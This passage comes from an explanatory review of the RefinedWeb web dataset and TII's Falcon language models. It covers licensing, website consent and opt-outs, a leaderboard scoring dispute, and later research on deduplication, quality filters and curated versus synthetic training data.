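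The curated text is harder to assess because the datasheet appendix in the Falcon report refers readers to the RefinedWeb paper, which doesn't cover that text. Almazrouei and colleagues noted that some providers had begun to forbid AI training on their data. They said the code in their data came from permissively licensed projects, but they mentioned no agreement with Reddit or Stack Overflow when describing the curated text.

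### How open were the licences?

According to *Falcon*, a blog post by the company noze, TII's first licence for Falcon-40B required royalties from commercial users above a revenue threshold, but TII moved the model to Apache 2.0 in June 2023. Apache 2.0 allows commercial use without royalties.

Falcon-180B has its own licence, based on Apache 2.0. Companies can build and sell products with the model for free, but the Technology Innovation Institute prohibits illegal or harmful uses and requires a separate agreement from anyone selling shared access to it. The Falcon report describes the licence for all three models as "permissive" in its abstract and the models as "open-source" in its conclusion. Falcon-180B's terms don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which rules out restrictions on how people use the software.

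The extract's open data licence, ODC-By, lets people reuse the collection if they credit it, but doesn't grant rights to the text of individual pages. In the NeurIPS version, Almazrouei and her co-authors disclaimed liability for any copyright or privacy violations arising from the dataset.

OSAI Index's *Falcon* (2025) is an outside rating of the openness of Falcon-H1, a TII model from May 2025. It is part of the European Open Source AI Index, which assesses models on 14 aspects of openness. Its reviewers credited TII with releasing the trained models but found only a "small sample" of the data, no training code and no open licence. Most of these findings don't apply directly to the 2023 models, but the comment on data does because it concerns the RefinedWeb extract.

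### Personal data, toxic text and the opt-out

Penedo and colleagues reported that they did no ethical review. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a tool that scores how rude or disrespectful a text is, and found RefinedWeb about as toxic as The Pile. They acknowledged that this doesn't measure social bias or other kinds of harm. The Technology Innovation Institute warns on the download page that the extract may contain email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Penedo and colleagues added in the NeurIPS version that they couldn't guarantee a dataset this large was free of personal data.

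The RefinedWeb paper's policy on removing pages changed between versions. The June datasheet said the dataset would not be updated or maintained. The NeurIPS version promised new releases if people asked to have pages removed, which website authors could do by email. A listing on an unrelated Hugging Face page, dat911zz's *testAPI*, gives 20 June 2023 as the date of the extract's last update. Perhaps nobody requested a removal after that, or perhaps TII received requests but didn't publish a new version.

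The opt-out covered only the public extract, so website owners had no way to find or remove their pages in the rest of RefinedWeb. It also couldn't affect copies people had already downloaded or models already trained on the pages.

The authors' other argument about consent was that Common Crawl respects robots.txt, a file in which website owners tell automated crawlers which pages to avoid. But *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) points out that Common Crawl checks the file only when it visits. RefinedWeb includes pages collected as far back as 2008, long before most website owners could have been thinking about language models. A site that later blocked the crawler would still be in the dataset.

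### What audits of the sources found

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined the websites behind the open datasets RefinedWeb, C4 and Dolma. They counted 33.2 million web domains in RefinedWeb. For the largest sources and a random sample of smaller ones, they used archived robots.txt files and terms of service to track how the sites' rules had changed.

By April 2024, an estimated 6.6% of RefinedWeb's tokens came from sites that completely blocked the crawler of at least one major AI or archiving organisation. In mid-2023 the figure for all three datasets had been about 1%. Most of these sites' owners therefore imposed the blocks after TII had collected their pages.

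Terms of service were a bigger problem. Longpre and colleagues estimated that 52.8% of RefinedWeb's tokens (plus or minus 30 percentage points) came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use. Such restrictions had grown by 26% to 53% in the previous year across the three datasets. If RefinedWeb followed that pattern, roughly 35% to 42% of its text was already under such terms in spring 2023. Crawlers usually ignore these terms, whose legal force is uncertain, but the terms weaken the argument that respecting robots.txt amounts to consent.

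Later studies found similar changes in other datasets. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) studied FineWeb-Edu, a newer educational dataset also drawn from Common Crawl. They found that more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their sites had since closed to Common Crawl. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found that about 60% of samples from the top domains in the image dataset CommonPool came from sites that restrict scraping.

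Developers can remove a website's pages from old data if the site later objects. For *Apertus* (2025), a Swiss language model, developers checked which websites had blocked any of a list of AI crawlers and removed those sites from every past crawl in the model's web data. TII couldn't have done quite the same when it built RefinedWeb, since OpenAI didn't announce a way to opt out of its crawler until August 2023, but it could have updated the public extract later.

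These audits miss sites that have always blocked Common Crawl, because it never collects them. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, measured the effect by comparing Common Crawl's list of Slovak websites with a random sample from the national registry. The list omitted about a third of the sites that opted out of AI training. Audits based on RefinedWeb's addresses are therefore better evidence about owners who objected late than about how many object overall.

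Lawenda also found that many opt-outs aren't the site owner's decision. Across 3.4 million websites in five European countries, default settings chosen by web platforms and hosting companies accounted for 15% to 78% of opt-outs, depending on the country. Blocking a crawler therefore doesn't reliably show what an author wants, and neither did leaving one unblocked when TII collected its data.

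## How were the papers received, and which claims have held up?

Later studies support the RefinedWeb paper's claim that web text can match The Pile. They contradict the idea that stricter deduplication always helps, and suggest that curated text helps in some mixtures but not others. Falcon-40B's lead over Meta's LLaMA models in 2023 depended on how a public leaderboard scored one test.

### The ICML rejection

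The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected the RefinedWeb paper in 2023, with scores of 8, 7, 6 and 3. Penedo and colleagues disclosed this when they resubmitted the paper to NeurIPS, and listed the changes they had made in response to the reviews. They had added comparisons with two more model families (OPT and Pythia), a toxicity analysis and a test of their pipeline on other datasets, and had moved material on the paper's limitations out of the appendix. NeurIPS accepted the new version for its datasets and benchmarks track.

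The test on other datasets was probably the most important addition, because it showed how much of RefinedWeb's lead over The Pile came from cleaning. The authors kept "Outperforming Curated Corpora" in the title, but claimed in a highlighted finding only that web text lets models "match" those trained on curated data. The plural "corpora" also went beyond their own experiments, since they had trained models on only one curated corpus, The Pile.

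### Falcon-40B and the leaderboard dispute

In mid-2023 Falcon-40B ranked above the LLaMA models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ran the same tests on many open models. In June Almazrouei called Falcon-40B the top open-source model, presumably referring to this ranking. But LLaMA's leaderboard score on MMLU, one of the four tests, was far below the one Meta had published. Analytics India Magazine reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had questioned the promotion of Falcon over LLaMA, and that another researcher, Yao Fu, had found LLaMA ahead on MMLU.

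Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the scoring software. Each MMLU question has four answers, labelled A to D. The test's original code compares the probabilities a model gives to the four letters and counts the most probable one as its answer. HELM, a test suite from Stanford, checks the token the model would write next, so the model gets no credit if that token is not one of the four letters. The leaderboard's software compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each with its letter and full text.

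| Model | Original code | HELM | Leaderboard's old method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B beat LLaMA 65B by about 4 points under the old method but lost by 7 to 8 points under the other two. Under those two, it also scored below the smaller LLaMA 30B, and Falcon-7B lost its small lead over LLaMA 7B.

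Users had already suspected a fault in a discussion thread on the leaderboard's site, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, where several blamed an error in how the software split LLaMA's text into tokens. One estimated that fixing it would put LLaMA 65B above the instruction-tuned version of Falcon-40B. Another cited Fu's code, which gave Falcon-40B only 49% on MMLU, but someone pointed out that this code had the models generate their answers, which the original test did not. The thread closed with a notice that the leaderboard now showed corrected results.

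Hugging Face had consulted people from both the LLaMA and Falcon teams, and its account doesn't suggest that TII did anything wrong. In November, Almazrouei and colleagues published MMLU scores that are almost the same as the HELM figures and put Falcon behind LLaMA.

There is less independent evidence on Falcon-180B. In *Cannot reproduce some MMLU task results of tiiuae/falcon-180B*, a leaderboard user, cody-bosonai, reran the MMLU tests and got lower scores than the leaderboard's in some subjects but not others. A difference in the user's setup could explain the lower scores, so they are weak evidence about the model.

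### Web text against The Pile

The claim that web text can match The Pile has held up best. The strongest outside support comes from *DataComp-LM*, a 2024 project for comparing training datasets. Its researchers fixed the model design and training method and changed only the data. They scored models on 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. With 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 140 billion tokens, they compared four public datasets:

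| Dataset | Contents | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RefinedWeb | Web only | 36.9 |
| RedPajama | Web and curated text | 35.3 |
| Dolma-V1 | Web and curated text | 35.0 |
| C4 | Web only | 34.2 |

RefinedWeb therefore beat two datasets that included sources such as Wikipedia. The lead is small, though, and the *DataComp-LM* researchers said they could not sufficiently explore run-to-run variation. The lead may also have little to do with leaving out curated text. RefinedWeb's team extracted text from the original HTML, while the other three datasets used Common Crawl's ready-made text files. When the *DataComp-LM* researchers tested extraction separately, smaller models scored 24.5 with RefinedWeb's extraction tool and 20.7 with the ready-made files. Better cleaning could account for much of the advantage, as it could in the RefinedWeb paper's own experiments.

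Guilherme Penedo, RefinedWeb's first author, has since repeated the comparison with The Pile while working at Hugging Face. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo and seven co-authors trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each of twelve public datasets. Their chart seems to list the datasets by score, with RefinedWeb sixth and The Pile eleventh. They used The Pile as published, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do after equally thorough cleaning.

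The argument about supply looks stronger than it did in 2023. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens, three times as many as RefinedWeb. Some well-known open datasets also still consist mainly of web text. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes one of them, OLMo-Mix-1124, as containing 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from the web.

### Why more deduplication can make the data worse

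In the NeurIPS version, Penedo and colleagues concluded that "stringent deduplication improves zero-shot performance across datasets consistently". Penedo's later work shows that this isn't always true.

FineWeb's team used basic filtering to reduce 96 Common Crawl snapshots, each a separate crawl of the web, to about 36 trillion tokens. They then removed near-copies across all the snapshots, working from newest to oldest and comparing each snapshot with what they had already kept. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on the result were barely better than models trained on the text before deduplication, and far worse than models trained on RefinedWeb.

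To find out why, the team looked at a snapshot from 2013. Deduplication across all the snapshots had left about 31 billion tokens of it. They made a second dataset of 171 billion tokens from the removed text, deduplicating it only within that snapshot. A model trained on the removed text did better than one trained on the kept text. When they read samples, they found more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text in the kept text. This makes sense if good pages tend to stay online and appear in many crawls, while much of what appears only once is junk.

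The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens, five times as many. Models trained on this version matched those trained on RefinedWeb. *The FineWeb Datasets* suggests that most of the benefit comes from removing huge groups of copies, and that removing groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

The difference came from how much of the web the team compared at once, not from the similarity threshold. FineWeb used 14 buckets of 8 hashes, so by the MinHash formula the chance of catching two pages with a similarity of 0.75 is 1 − (1 − 0.75^8)^14, or 77%. RefinedWeb's figure is 76%.

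RefinedWeb may have avoided the problem partly by accident. Because its team had limited computing power, it deduplicated the data in 100 parts, each with a hundredth of every crawl. If copies of a page at different addresses fell into these parts at random, a page with *n* copies would keep about 100 × (1 − 0.99^*n*) of them. A page with ten copies would keep nine or ten, while one with 100,000 would keep about 100. The method therefore removed most copies from the huge groups and mostly spared the small ones. But it also removed pages that Common Crawl had revisited at the same address, so in that respect it was closer to the unsuccessful FineWeb method.

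Deduplication is still standard practice, but the evidence supports removing mass-produced copies rather than as much repetition as possible. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese project that deduplicated its Japanese text because duplicates are known to harm performance. The *DataComp-LM* researchers, however, got nearly the same results from two deduplication methods, and removing pages with similar meanings lowered their score slightly, from 27.5 to 27.1.

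### The filters that RefinedWeb's team avoided

The biggest improvement since RefinedWeb has come from learned quality filters, which Penedo and colleagues had avoided for fear of bias. *DataComp-LM* started with RefinedWeb's rules and tested seven ways of selecting better pages. The best was a simple fastText classifier trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from instructions with answers and popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other half were random pages from the paper's own reproduction of RefinedWeb.

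Keeping only the 10% of pages the classifier rated highest produced a score of 41.0 with 7-billion-parameter models, compared with 36.9 for RefinedWeb. The score depended heavily on the examples used to train the classifier, and one trained to prefer pages resembling Wikipedia produced only 35.7. Three of the seven methods, including one based on how many links a page attracts, did worse than no extra filter.

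Penedo also changed course with FineWeb-Edu. The team used Meta's Llama 3 model to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a smaller model to imitate the ratings. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on the ARC science questions. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* shows that the method was still in use in October 2026. Its researchers rebuilt the filter with a different model because they objected to restrictions on the original.

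The concern about bias remains. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that the educational filter favours pages about teaching, history and politics over those about business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was also worse than the FineWeb model at predicting text from a Twitter collection used to study African American English. Penedo and colleagues had feared this kind of loss, although the filter also made the model worse at predicting text from other informal sources such as Reddit and 4chan.

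Classifiers can also discard good writing. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) repeated the *DataComp-LM* setup and found many well-written, informative pages to which the classifier gave a 0% chance of being high quality. This probably happened because all the "bad" examples used to train the classifier came from RefinedWeb, which contains much good text. RefinedWeb's team was right that learned filters have a drawback, but by avoiding them it gave up a large gain in test scores.

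### Does curated text add anything?

The Falcon report found no significant gain from curated text on English tasks, though neither Falcon paper claimed that curated text was useless. Later results suggest that the value of curated text depends on how good the web text is.

*DataComp-LM* replaced a third of the web text in four datasets with a mixture of Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv and GitHub, and trained 1-billion-parameter models on each version.

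| Web text | Web only | With one-third curated text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| RedPajama's web portion | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline (learned filter) | 31.1 | 29.9 |

Adding curated text to RefinedWeb raised its score by 1.4 points, which seems to contradict the Falcon report, but the two experiments differ in several ways. The Falcon team added one kind of text at a time, while this mixture combined five sources, including code. On a broader set of 53 tasks, RefinedWeb gained only 0.2 points. Adding curated text to DCLM-Baseline, the best web dataset, lowered its score, which is closer to what the Falcon team expected. Even so, the DCLM researchers added code and mathematics datasets when they built their final 7-billion-parameter model.

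In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft trained phi-1.5 mostly on about 20 billion tokens of textbook-style writing that language models had generated on 20,000 chosen topics. For comparison, they trained a second model on web text and code, including 88 billion tokens selected from RefinedWeb with a learned filter, and a third on a mixture of all of these data. All three models have 1.3 billion parameters, the same as the smaller Falcon-RW model.

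| Test | Falcon-RW 1B | Filtered web and code | phi-1.5 (mostly synthetic) | Synthetic, web and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winogrande | 60.7% | 60.4% | 73.4% | 74.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 28.2% | 32.9% | 44.4% | 44.9% |
| HellaSwag | 46.6% | 47.8% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| MMLU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 37.6% | 37.9% |
| HumanEval (code) | 0% | 17.2% | 34.1% | 41.4% |

Synthetic text brought large gains in science, exam questions and code, but almost none on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage. Adding web text to the synthetic text made little difference except in code and mathematics. Some of the gain may come from the exercises and answers in the synthetic textbooks, which resemble the tests. The method still depends on the web, because the models that generated the textbooks were trained on large amounts of human writing and the prompts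 included samples of web text.

Li and colleagues also said that their web-only model beat Falcon-RW with just 15% of the data. Their 88 billion tokens are about 15% of RefinedWeb's public extract, but Falcon-RW was trained on only 350 billion tokens, so the correct figure is about 25%. That is still a good result for filtering. The code scores are the clearest sign of what web text lacks. Falcon-RW solved none of the HumanEval problems, and neither did the much larger Falcon-7B, whose training data was only 3% code.

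*Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) found that, in a later stage of training, synthetic material organised as complete textbooks worked better than rewrites of separate passages. The effect appeared in two model settings, but the researchers trained each version only once.

### What TII uses now

TII kept RefinedWeb as its main source for the next generation of models, but gradually gave selected text a larger role. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes an 11-billion-parameter model trained in four stages. Cojocaru and Alobeidli are co-authors, but Almazrouei is not.

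| Model or stage | Tokens (billions) | English web | Other web | Code | Other curated text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-7B | 1,500 | 79% | 3% | 3% | 15% |
| Falcon-40B | 1,000 | 74.6% | 7.5% | 5% | 12.9% |
| Falcon-180B | 3,500 | 76.3% | 7.5% | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Falcon2-11B, stage 1 | 4,500 | 69.1% | 16.6% | 2.2% | 12.1% |
| Falcon2-11B, stage 2 | 250 | 57% | 15.8% | 10.6% | 16.6% |
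| Falcon2-11B, stage 3 | 250 | 61% | 15% | 10.5% | 13.5% |

The table also corrects the Falcon report, which said all three original models used the same mixture. Falcon-7B's only non-English web text was French, and Falcon-40B had more code than the other two.

In the fourth stage, TII trained Falcon2-11B on 500 billion tokens from a private mixture of high-quality general, technical, code, maths and reasoning text, repeating the mixture several times. The original team had avoided repeating any source because they feared the models would memorise it. Malartic and colleagues also found that RefinedWeb's filtering rules, which the original team had tuned only for English, worked less well in other languages. Adapted rules removed a further 6% to 13% of the text in ten European languages.

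TII also began using a learned filter to select pages on one subject. *Falcon Mamba* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose web data came mainly from RefinedWeb but also included maths pages selected by a fastText classifier. Selecting pages by subject is a narrower use of a filter than judging their general quality, but it still departs from RefinedWeb's approach.

The larger change came with Falcon-H1 in May 2025. The Technology Innovation Institute explained that avoiding repetition leads to mixtures "dominated by web samples", because web text is much more plentiful than high-quality text. It had concluded that the risk of memorisation "might be a bit overestimated" and that it could reuse good text more often without harm. The institute's *Falcon-H1-Tiny*, about a later set of very small models, reports that this repetition improved Falcon-H1 without apparent overfitting.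 In the same post, the institute gives FineWeb as an example of "lower quality data", in contrast to curated text.

According to an online summary of the *Falcon-H1* technical report, raw web text made up as little as 12% to 15% of the data mixture for the larger models by the end of training, compared with 84% for Falcon-180B. Most of the rest was code, maths and rewritten high-quality text. If TII's rewritten text was originally from web pages, the web's real share is higher.
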